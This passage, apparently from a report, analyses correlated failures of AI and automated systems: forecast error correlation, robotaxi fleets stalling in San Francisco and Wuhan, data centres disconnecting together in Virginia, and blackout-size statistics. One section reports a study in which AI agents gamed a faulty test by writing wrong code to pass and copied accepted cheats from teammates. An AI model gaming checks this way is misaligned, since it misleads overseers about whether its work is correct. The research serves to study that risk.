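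If demand forecasts were this strongly correlated, buying several would achieve little. When n forecasts have the same typical error σ and every pair has correlation r, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by 1,000 MW. Averaging three forecasts with independent errors would reduce the typical error to 577 MW. If the errors had a correlation of 0.77, the mean of Spiro's three pairs, it would fall only to 920 MW, so an operator paying for three forecasts could safely cut its reserve only slightly.

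There are good reasons not to apply the correlation of 0.77 directly to a grid. Because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, the errors are bound to be somewhat correlated. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions. The models are also old by now, and they received only a question and some background, whereas a grid forecaster gets new measurements every few minutes. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the 154 most suspicious questions.

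Spiro also compared the models with the people who forecast on Metaculus. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people's errors varied across subject areas in much the same way as the models' did, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. If so, a person who checks an AI's work may sometimes share its blind spots. The evidence is thin, because it covers only five subject areas and the resemblance was absent from questions resolved later. The human forecasts were also considerably more accurate overall.

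### Shared flaws or hard cases

Models can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all days are calm and half are stormy. Two forecasting models are never wrong on calm days, and on stormy days each is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each is then wrong on 20% of all days. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will be wrong on 4% of days, but both are wrong on 8%, because all their errors fall on stormy days.

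"Monoculture" is the usual term for many users depending on the same or very similar models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim that language models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. Kim and colleagues' baseline did not account for how hard each question was. When Jo and colleagues analysed the same leaderboards with a baseline that did, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The objection deserves some weight, partly because Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

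But the new baseline can also hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If similar models all miss a question because of a shared flaw, the calculation attributes their errors to the question's difficulty. The researchers demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common. These models showed no excess agreement when analysed alone, but did once other companies' models were added for comparison. The two experiments therefore don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared flaws.

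For a grid operator, how often the forecasts fail together matters more than the baseline. In the storm example, both forecasts are wrong on 8% of days, whichever baseline is used. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their 27 programs, holding that it matters to users that the programs fail together, but not why they do.

The best remedy depends on why the models fail together. If two models share a flaw, replacing one with a sufficiently different model should help. If stormy days are hard for every model, replacing one will help much less, but the operator can keep more power stations in reserve when a storm is coming.

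Developers can sometimes make models less likely to fail together without finding new data. Training usually involves random choices, and an unlucky one can lead to a mistake that another training run would avoid. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this mathematically for models that sort cases into two classes. Its result covers learning methods that usually produce the same model from different samples of data when the random choices are the same. Running such a method several times on the same data, with new random choices each time, makes it exponentially less likely that all the resulting models get a particular case wrong. This holds only for cases that the method would usually get right.

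They also proved that retraining cannot make up for missing data. Suppose a severe ice storm hits a region in one year out of 20, on average. The chance that ten years of records contain no such storm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and every model trained on those records might misjudge the next storm. Reducing that 60% to 1% would take about 90 years of records. Ten regions could supply these with nine years each, if storms hit them independently. Training on the pooled records would make the regions' models more alike but less likely to fail together in an ice storm.

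### Faults that spread between agents

The flaws described so far were in the systems from the start, but AI systems that can see one another's work may also pick up bad behaviour while running. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Each agent had to write a program and could check it against a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that gave the wrong answer just to pass.

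Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. At these rates, two agents working separately would both cheat about 0.5% of the time, compared with nearly 7% if the second could see the first one's accepted work. Testing each agent by itself would miss most of the risk that both cheat.

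Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record helps. A utility whose agents share a log of past repairs might need to delete bad entries rather than just mark them as wrong.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

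The choice of supplier mattered more here than in the leaderboard data. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied cheats that had been accepted, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mixing agents from different suppliers might therefore slow the spread of cheats. Choosing a particular supplier does not guarantee resistance to copying, however, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

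All the tasks were programming problems, 14 of the 17 experiments used the same model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the large networks, no agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The findings are most relevant to agents that write software for a utility or read one another's reports. A protective relay or an ordinary demand forecaster never receives another system's work, so it cannot pick up a fault in this way.

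### What to measure on a grid

The AI models in these studies answered exam questions, ranked job applicants, predicted events and wrote code, but none ran a power grid. Much of the AI that grid operators use is narrow machine learning, often trained on one utility's own data. These systems' errors may be less alike than those of language models, which learn from much of the same text, or more alike if most products use the same few weather forecasts.

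Researchers could find out whether AI systems fail together by testing real products on the same past data. For example, they could give two suppliers' demand-forecasting models thirty years of weather and count the hours in which both underestimated demand by more than the operator's reserve. Overestimates would cost money but would not cause a blackout. The test would be fair only if neither model had trained on those years. The correlation between the models' errors over all hours would be less useful than this count, because two models could make similar small errors on ordinary days and still fail separately in storms, or the reverse.

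Researchers would need to know which controllers share an underlying model, software version, data feeds or update times. When one operator found a flaw, researchers would record how many other operators had it, and whether anything triggered it elsewhere before the supplier fixed it. Where agents exchange messages or records, researchers would also have to test them together.

One operator could not collect enough failures alone. If two systems each fail on one day in 1,000 and β is 0.1, they fail together about once in 27 years, so one operator would need around 270 years to observe ten joint failures. A hundred operators who pooled their records would need less than three years. For software with extremely low failure rates, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that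 separately written versions fail independently.

The nuclear industry took 33 years to record its 341 common-cause failures. An inventory such as New York's would not show how often an AI product fails at several utilities at once. Without failure records, an operator has to guess β for an AI system and its backup. At the failure rate above, both would fail together about every 250 years if β is 0.01, and every 27 years if it is 0.1.

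## When many machines take the same safe action at once

Most of the joint failures described so far began with a flaw, such as a bad update or a model that forecasts storms badly, but machines can also cause an accident together when each does what its designers intended. A driverless car that cannot determine how to proceed usually stops, which is sensible for one car on a quiet street. If hundreds stop on the same evening, they can block the roads that ambulances need. A data centre can protect its computers by disconnecting from an unsteady grid, but the grid becomes less steady if sixty data centres do so together.

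For this to happen, many machines must follow similar rules and meet the same trigger at about the same time. Their response must also use up something they share, such as road space, remote staff's time or the grid's ability to balance supply and demand. Tests of a single machine are unlikely to reveal the problem, because one machine uses so little of the shared resource.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

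Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark on major roads. Police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its blog post about the blackout, that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then waits until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they worked in smaller outages.

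Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Some traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up parking the cars or returning them to depots. The company did not explain why the surge came so late. Night was falling, which may have made the intersections harder for the cars to judge.

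| What happened in the blackout | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Dark traffic lights that Waymo's cars crossed that day | Over 7,000 |
| Stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help | 1,593 |
| Cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand | At least 63 |

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gave the last figure in its account of a public hearing in March 2026. That figure fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that was the number of stops, and each car made nearly two on average.

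Some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so their number overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark light, Waymo's cars would have crossed more than four dark lights for each long stop. The cars therefore handled most of these intersections correctly, and the trouble came from the minority of cases in which a car had to wait.

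In January a Waymo representative told the commission that the stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). SFCTA gave details of at least three, in which Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At the hearing, city officials also showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

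Emergency crews can call a Waymo hotline when a car is in their way. The surge in requests from cars created obstructions, and Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline. In one case, city officials said, the company took almost an hour to respond.

### How the queue grows

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose remote staff can clear 20 requests a minute, and during a blackout 50 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars have asked for help and 200 have received it, so 300 are waiting. At 20 a minute, the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

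If a requests arrive each minute and helpers clear c of them, where a is larger than c, then after t minutes:

cars waiting = (a − c) × t

wait for the last car = (a − c) × t ÷ c

| Situation | Requests a minute | Cleared a minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 10 | 20 | None | None |
| Blackout | 50 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout, with twice as many helpers | 50 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
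| Blackout, with cars asking 70% less often | 15 | 20 | None | None |

On an ordinary evening, the helpers are busy only half the time. A small team can serve a large fleet because different cars usually need help at different times. In a blackout, all the cars need help at once, and the queue keeps growing even if the company doubles the team. Reducing how often the cars request help works better, and it doesn't require the company to pay people to sit idle on most days.

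If requests fell to 5 a minute after those ten minutes, the helpers would still need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. But each waiting car can block others. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate problem.

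A staged rollout would probably miss this kind of failure. If the company first tried its rule on a twentieth of these cars, a blackout would produce only 2.5 requests a minute, which the helpers could clear easily. Asking a person to approve risky actions is a standard safeguard against AI accidents, but in San Francisco it caused some of the obstruction because hundreds of cars relied on the same group of people.

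Waymo's remedy resembles the last row of the table. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark intersections without asking for help. It also gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. But letting cars proceed without asking removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. If the instruction were wrong for some type of intersection, it would be wrong for every car in the region.

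### Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a large city in central China. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report. In a statement, police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said that passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic officer in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure police say*.

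One passenger's car stopped in the middle of an elevated road, with lorries driving fast on both sides. The passenger told reporters that pressing the emergency button did not connect them to anyone. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the edge of the road, so it probably had not been stuck because of a mechanical breakdown.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary published by 数智研究社 in July, gives a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal-risk" rule requiring each car to put itself in the safest state it could, and the cars stopped where they were. It reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped, many of them on the city's ring roads, and mentions several rear-end collisions. The collisions don't contradict the police statement, since they may not have injured anyone.

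This explanation is plausible, partly because Baidu's customer service had blamed the network on the night, but the article names no source for it. Later that month, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. Baidu had still not disclosed it by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

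If the cars did lose contact with the cloud, Wuhan differs from San Francisco in two ways. Something in the network was broken, even though each car followed its rule correctly. And hiring more remote staff would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day and reopened it in some suburban districts in August, about four months later. The failure also affected companies whose cars had not stopped. They could not enlarge their fleets because China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Permits resumed gradually after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

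### China's rule for cars that lose contact

China was already preparing a national safety standard for automated driving. According to 数智研究社, the draft that went for approval in June 2026 required a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Such a rule would address both stoppages, since the cars in San Francisco were waiting for remote staff who were too busy to answer.

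Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the government published the final, mandatory standard in August and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires automated cars to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and specifies when and how they must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. A Baidu subsidiary was among the companies that helped write it.

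Under the standard, testers will examine the manufacturer's procedures and safety case, and test the driving system to confirm the results. These checks should show whether a car can pull over without help, but they may not show what happens when a hundred cars pull over on the same ring road, where there might not be room for all of them.

Shanghai measures that took effect in October 2026 require companies to send someone to an immobilised driverless test car within 15 minutes, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Companies must also have one remote safety officer for each car or, with official approval, one for every three. At one to three, a fleet of 829 cars would need about 276 officers on duty, which would remove much of the saving from having no drivers. The 15-minute limit is realistic for a single breakdown but would be very hard to meet if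 hundreds of cars had stopped and the streets were jammed.

### Waymo's later stoppages

Waymo told the regulator in January 2026 that its fixes for blackouts were in place. Its cars blocked streets in San Francisco again in July and November, but neither stoppage began with traffic lights going out.

On 4 July, dozens of cars stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away. A rule to keep enough charge for a long traffic jam, or to stay away from the crowd, might have prevented this, but instructions for crossing dark intersections could not have.

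On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane. It is unclear how many cars stopped as a precaution and how many were disabled by the water, so this may be only partly a case of machines taking a safe action.

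Waymo had been trying to keep its cars out of floodwater. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. A later flood in Atlanta caught another car despite a software update, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). Making the cars more cautious about water protects passengers, but too much caution can leave them blocking the street, and during a storm the same setting affects every car in the city.

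The blackout fixes have therefore not been tested by another blackout of that size, and they did not solve the wider problem of many cars stopping for the same reason. Waymo does seem to be handling its fleet better. It cut the number of cars on the road before the November storm and suspended service that morning. When more storms approached the following week, it paused service at 4 a.m., before the cars could get into trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

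A pause is itself a safe action that the whole fleet takes at once. It causes the city little trouble today because people can still drive, take a bus or call another taxi. If most residents had given up their cars for robotaxis, withdrawing the fleet before a flood could leave many people with no way to get out.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Power grids have the same problem, though the best-documented case did not involve AI control. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed in an area with many data centres, later identified as northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how relays correctly disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This one had not cleared, so the area had six short circuits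 in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

When the voltage dips, a data centre switches at once to backup power, usually from batteries. In many designs, it returns to the grid when the dip ends. Many centres also count the dips, and typically three within one minute make a centre switch to its backup system and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. This is reasonable for one building, since repeated dips may be a sign of worse to come.

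At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of centres at about 70, while Data Center Dynamics reported 60 in *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off the...*

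The loss of demand left the grid with too much supply. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC found no significant operating problems but warned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of power stations, not for losing so much demand.

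The dip-counting rule also made the response unusually abrupt. NERC's timings show that no one-minute period had more than four dips. A centre set to disconnect at the fifth dip in a minute would have stayed connected, provided its batteries could handle the extra dips. If centres had used different limits, they would not all have disconnected at the third dip.

About 1,500 MW of demand disconnected again in February 2025, and a much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a line failure that morning led data centres to disconnect 2,970 MW. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect another 1,099 MW. Demand fell by a net 3,800 MW or so, just under 4% of what PJM was supplying.

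The second wave is important because the first group's safe action triggered it. In 2024, the data centres disconnected because of repeated faults on one line, whereas in 2026 some disconnected because others had, as in a cascade. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the standards allow 30.

Grid engineers call the remedy ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. Wind and solar farms once also disconnected too readily because of their electronics, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Data centres still have no mandatory federal standard. Six days before the July 2026 event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable rules for them. NERC must submit the first set by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027.

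Cutting consumption can help the grid if operators ask for it. In the trial described earlier, a data centre did this to relieve a simulated emergency. The Virginia data centres cut their consumption without warning, when the grid did not need it. AI that manages flexible demand could cause either result, depending on what its devices do when they lose contact or receive the same bad signal. The European heating and cooling devices described earlier together control more demand than the grid lost in Virginia in 2024.

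### How large these accidents could become

All of these accidents were small compared with a major blackout. The largest data-centre event removed about 6% as much demand as the North American blackout of 2003, and the centres had their own backup power. In San Francisco, the substation fire did far more damage than the 829 cars that made its effects worse, although a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could easily kill someone.

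The small size of these incidents is only limited reassurance, because it partly reflects how few machines were involved. In Virginia, the demand that disconnected grew by about two and a half times between 2024 and 2026. Robotaxis are still a small share of city traffic, but a fleet ten times as large would probably do more than ten times the damage if it also blocked the streets that other vehicles use to get around it. Protective disconnections can also end in a national blackout, as they did in Spain in 2025, when power plants tripped one after another.

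The cases support part of the argument that AI makes larger accidents possible. Similar rules made machines in many places act together, and the good records of individual machines did not prevent this. Waymo's cars can have low crash rates and still block a city. But the Virginia centres followed simple fixed rules, so this can happen without AI. AI adds to the risk when it replaces people who would have reacted differently from one another. At a dark traffic light, some human drivers hesitate and others push through, which causes crashes but makes it unlikely that hundreds of them will wait for the same helpers.

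Central control can also prevent such accidents. Waymo could take its whole fleet off the road before a storm, faster than any authority could clear thousands of independent drivers. An operator needs to know how many machines a network can tolerate disconnecting or stalling at once to use that power well. NERC recommends that grid planners study how much demand could disconnect after a fault. San Francisco would need a similar estimate for robotaxis, but at the March hearing Waymo would not disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

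## Whether efficiency gains use up safety margins

A grid's safety margin determines how many machines it can lose at once and keep running, and maintaining that margin costs money every day. People who expect AI to cause larger accidents assume that operators will use better forecasts and control to run with less margin. Researchers have studied this kind of trade-off for more than 20 years, though mostly for older technology. They began with the record of past blackouts, in which the few largest account for much of the total damage.

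### How large blackouts get

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events make up much of the total loss. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, examined blackouts reported between 1984 and 2006. Those above about 1,000 MW closely fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a blackout is larger than x is

(m ÷ x)ᵏ

Here m is the smallest size included, and the exponent k determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. If k is 2, blackouts above 2,000 MW are 100 times as common as those above 20,000 MW. Hines and colleagues estimated k at 1.2, which makes the smaller blackouts only about 16 times as common.

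If losses are proportional to blackout size, the largest fraction q of blackouts causes a share q^(1 − 1/k) of the total loss, where q is 0.01 for the largest 1%.

| Exponent k | Share of losses from the largest 1% of blackouts | Share from the smaller half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 21% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 11% |

If the exponent is 1.2, an AI system that prevented the smaller half of these blackouts would reduce losses by 11%. That benefit would disappear if the system also made the largest 1% about a quarter more frequent. If the exponent is 2, the largest 1% would have to become almost four times as frequent to cancel the benefit.

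The exponent may be even lower than 1.2. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) corrected the recorded sizes of four large western blackouts and analysed the continent's two main grids separately. It estimated an exponent of 0.98 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern one, where the fit was poor. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collected figures from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China that give exponents of 0.6 to 0.9 on the same scale.

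At an exponent of 1 or less, the formula for shares fails because the average size becomes infinite. No real blackout can be larger than the grid, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the size of the largest possible blackout. At an exponent of exactly 1, blackouts of 10,000 to 100,000 MW are a tenth as common as those of 1,000 to 10,000 MW but cause the same total loss.

An engineer who assumed a thinner tail would badly underestimate the risk of very large blackouts. The average western blackout above 100 MW was roughly 1,500 MW. If sizes had followed an exponential distribution with that average, a blackout as large as the one in August 1996, which cut off 30,390 MW, would be expected less than once in 100 million years.

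Carreras and colleagues estimated that, if cost is proportional to size, western blackouts above 1,000 MW cause nearly three times as much total loss as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If larger blackouts also last longer, as the researchers think, the ratio is about twelve. The lower figure may be safer to use, because Hines and colleagues found no significant link between size and duration, although the duration records are poor.

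The heavy tail also makes it hard to tell whether the risk has changed. The western grid had about five blackouts a year above 100 MW. In a simulation based on its record, the one-year average blackout size came within 500 MW of the true average only 15% of the time, and the ten-year average only about half the time. An operator could use AI for a decade, see smaller blackouts than before, and still not know whether the largest had become more likely.

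### A grid that drifts towards its limit

A grid can lose margin without anyone deciding to reduce it. The best-known account of how this happens is the OPA model, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research consortium PSERC and the University of Alaska. It simulates a grid over many years, repeating these steps each day:

1. Demand rises slightly, by about 2% a year.
2. Lines may fail at random. The program finds the cheapest way to supply customers over the remaining lines, and cuts customers off only if it has to.
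3. Each overloaded line may then fail too. After any such failure the program redirects the power again, and it continues until no more lines fail. The demand it could not supply is the size of the blackout.
4. After a blackout, the lines involved get slightly more capacity. The program adds generating capacity when the spare amount runs low.

A grid with few blackouts gets few upgrades, so growing demand gradually uses up its margin. As the grid weakens, blackouts become more common, and the upgrades that follow make it stronger again. In one simulation described by Dobson and colleagues, the average load on the lines settled at about 70% of capacity. The sizes of the simulated blackouts followed a power law over part of their range, much as real ones do.

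Better control might not reduce blackouts for long in such a grid, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose demand grows by 2% a year and each blackout leads to upgrades that add 0.5% to the grid's capacity. Capacity then keeps up with demand only if there are four blackouts a year. If AI prevents two of them, capacity grows by only 1% a year, and the lines become more heavily loaded until there are four blackouts a year again.

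Those four could also be larger than before. Suppose a grid needs 40 line upgrades a year to keep up with demand, and that a small blackout leads to one upgrade and a large one to ten. With 20 small blackouts and two large ones a year, the grid gets the 40 it needs. If AI then prevents 15 of the small ones, the grid gets only 25. If AI keeps small blackouts at five a year, loading rises until there are 3.5 large ones a year, which brings upgrades back to 40.

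Dobson and colleagues describe a test of this effect on a standard 118-node network. They stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, to represent operators handling minor trouble better. Small failures became rarer, but after the grid settled into its new long-run state, large ones were more common than before. They compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a fire that escapes control burns far more.

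An AI assistant that helps a control room resolve minor overloads would act much like the change in this test. Large failures increased in the test because fewer small failures led to fewer upgrades. A utility could avoid this problem by continuing to upgrade lines even when AI makes the upgrades seem less urgent, so the test does not show that the assistant is harmful in itself.

### Why the last part of the margin matters most

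Dobson and colleagues think real grids operate near a critical point, the threshold between failures that die out and failures that keep spreading. Suppose each failed line causes λ further failures on average. If λ is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of

1 ÷ (1 − λ)

failures, including the first. The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. Cutting the margin enough to raise λ from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 0.2 failures to the average. The same increase from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

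A model with 1,000 identical parts shows the same jump. When the parts carried an average load of 60% of their limit, large cascades were very unlikely. The critical point was an average load of 80%. At a load of 90%, a small disturbance had an 80% chance of making all 1,000 parts fail. Real grids are more varied and have automatic protections that this model leaves out, so these percentages do not apply to them. But the harm from using up a given amount of margin depends on how much margin the grid had to begin with.

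### Whether real grids drift this way

Self-organised criticality is the idea that a system moves to its critical point by itself. In the standard illustration, grains fall one by one on a sandpile, and its sides steepen until each new grain may set off a slide of almost any size. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) compared 15 years of North American blackouts with a sandpile model and found similar statistics.

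In 2005, Weron and Simonsen challenged this conclusion in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, using four more years of the same records. They argued that waits between events in a self-organised critical system should become exponentially rarer as they get longer, but long waits between blackouts were more common than that. Blackouts were also seasonal, with about 30% of them in July and August. They did not dispute the heavy tail, and estimated its exponent as 1.

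Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the waits between blackouts reflect what starts them, such as storms, and not how the grid responds. They also showed that the waits fit a random process whose average rate changes slowly over the years. This largely answers the objection about waiting times, but there is still little positive evidence for self-organisation. If past blackouts affect later ones through upgrades, blackout sizes should show some memory. On a scale where 0.5 means no memory, the value was 0.60 for the eastern grid and 0.46 for the western grid.

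A heavy tail can also arise in other ways. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, simulated cascades on several networks, including a simplified version of the western US grid. When every line had the same proportion of spare capacity, blackouts followed a power law only if lines could carry about twice their normal load. With less spare capacity, blackouts were either very small or very large, with almost none in between. The N-1 rule made it much less likely that losing two lines would start a cascade, but it didn't eliminate the largest blackouts.

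Kornbluth and colleagues suggest that grids may be near a critical point because electricity companies compromise between safety and price. The companies pay to avoid catastrophic blackouts but accept smaller ones because preventing them all would cost too much. If companies do aim for a tolerable level of risk, AI that lowers the risk lets them save money until the risk returns to that level. This would support the premise about margins even if the sandpile comparison is wrong. In that case, regulators could also prevent the loss of margin by demanding a lower level of risk.

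It is unclear from the historical record whether operators trade safety for efficiency. Hines and colleagues expected large blackouts to have become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, because utilities had installed much more information technology. After adjusting for growing demand and leaving out blackouts caused by hurricanes and other natural disasters, they found no decrease. Operators may have used the better technology to run the grid closer to its limits, but the opening of electricity markets or better reporting could also explain the result.

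Hines and colleagues found it hard to support with data the common suspicion that the 2003 blackout was so large because companies were pushing power lines closer to their limits. The 2003 blackout affected 17% of the US population, but one in 1965 had already affected 15%.

OPA also leaves out planners' responses to near misses and simulated failures, because it upgrades lines only after a blackout. AI could strengthen that kind of planning by finding weak lines sooner. The drift in the model also depends on growing demand. AI that reduces heating energy would slow the drift, while the data centres that run AI would speed it up.

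### Demand control with and without larger blackouts

AI control of demand is a good test of the warning about small blackouts because it is meant to prevent minor shortages. In *For the Grid and Through the Grid*, Galli, Scaglione and Wang (2010) report that utilities have controlled demand since the 1930s by switching off water heaters and other appliances by remote signal. They warn that small field trials cannot reveal threats to the stability of a whole grid, partly because utilities often contain the trials to prevent cascades.

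*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) added demand control to the OPA model. The simulated grid had 400 nodes and 617 lines, and its demand changed every five minutes. Sudden bursts of extra demand occurred at random, as when many appliances switch on together. Smart devices postponed these bursts when total demand was above a set level. They ran the postponed tasks after demand had fallen below a second, lower level, at random times so that the tasks would not all start at once.

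Without control, the bursts made blackouts more frequent. With control, blackouts were no more frequent than in a grid without bursts, as long as the bursts were fairly small. Blackouts involving only one or two lines disappeared. The average blackout size rose slightly because there were more medium-sized blackouts, but the largest did not become more likely.

In the simulated grid, control prevented a gain in safety margin. Without control, the extra blackouts led to more upgrades, which left the lines less heavily loaded. Control led to fewer upgrades, and loading stayed at about the level of the grid without bursts. The smaller margin did not make the largest blackouts more likely.

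The researchers credit the result to moving demand to quieter hours. Other kinds of control they had tested in OPA, with time steps of a whole day, could not do this and had produced longer tails. When the bursts were large, the new method still reduced the number of blackouts, but not to the original level, and it shifted many of them to the night and early morning. The simulated grid was far less reliable than a real one, with a blackout about every three days even before the bursts.

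Earlier work by some of the same researchers had a less reassuring result. Each device measured the local grid frequency and postponed its task if the frequency was outside a set range. Small and medium swings became rarer, but large ones became more likely because many postponed tasks sometimes resumed together. Resuming them at random times did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers then let groups of devices communicate, so that when one reduced its consumption another could increase it. This left far fewer tasks waiting and almost eliminated the large swings. The two designs used the same appliances for the same purpose, so how AI coordinates demand may matter more than how much demand it controls.

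### Protection against expected hazards

Margins can also be too thin in particular places, even if the total is generous. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, explain this with an imaginary forest. A forester wants the largest average harvest after a fire. Sparks are more likely to land in some places than others, and a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Treeless strips stop a fire, but they take up land that could have grown timber.

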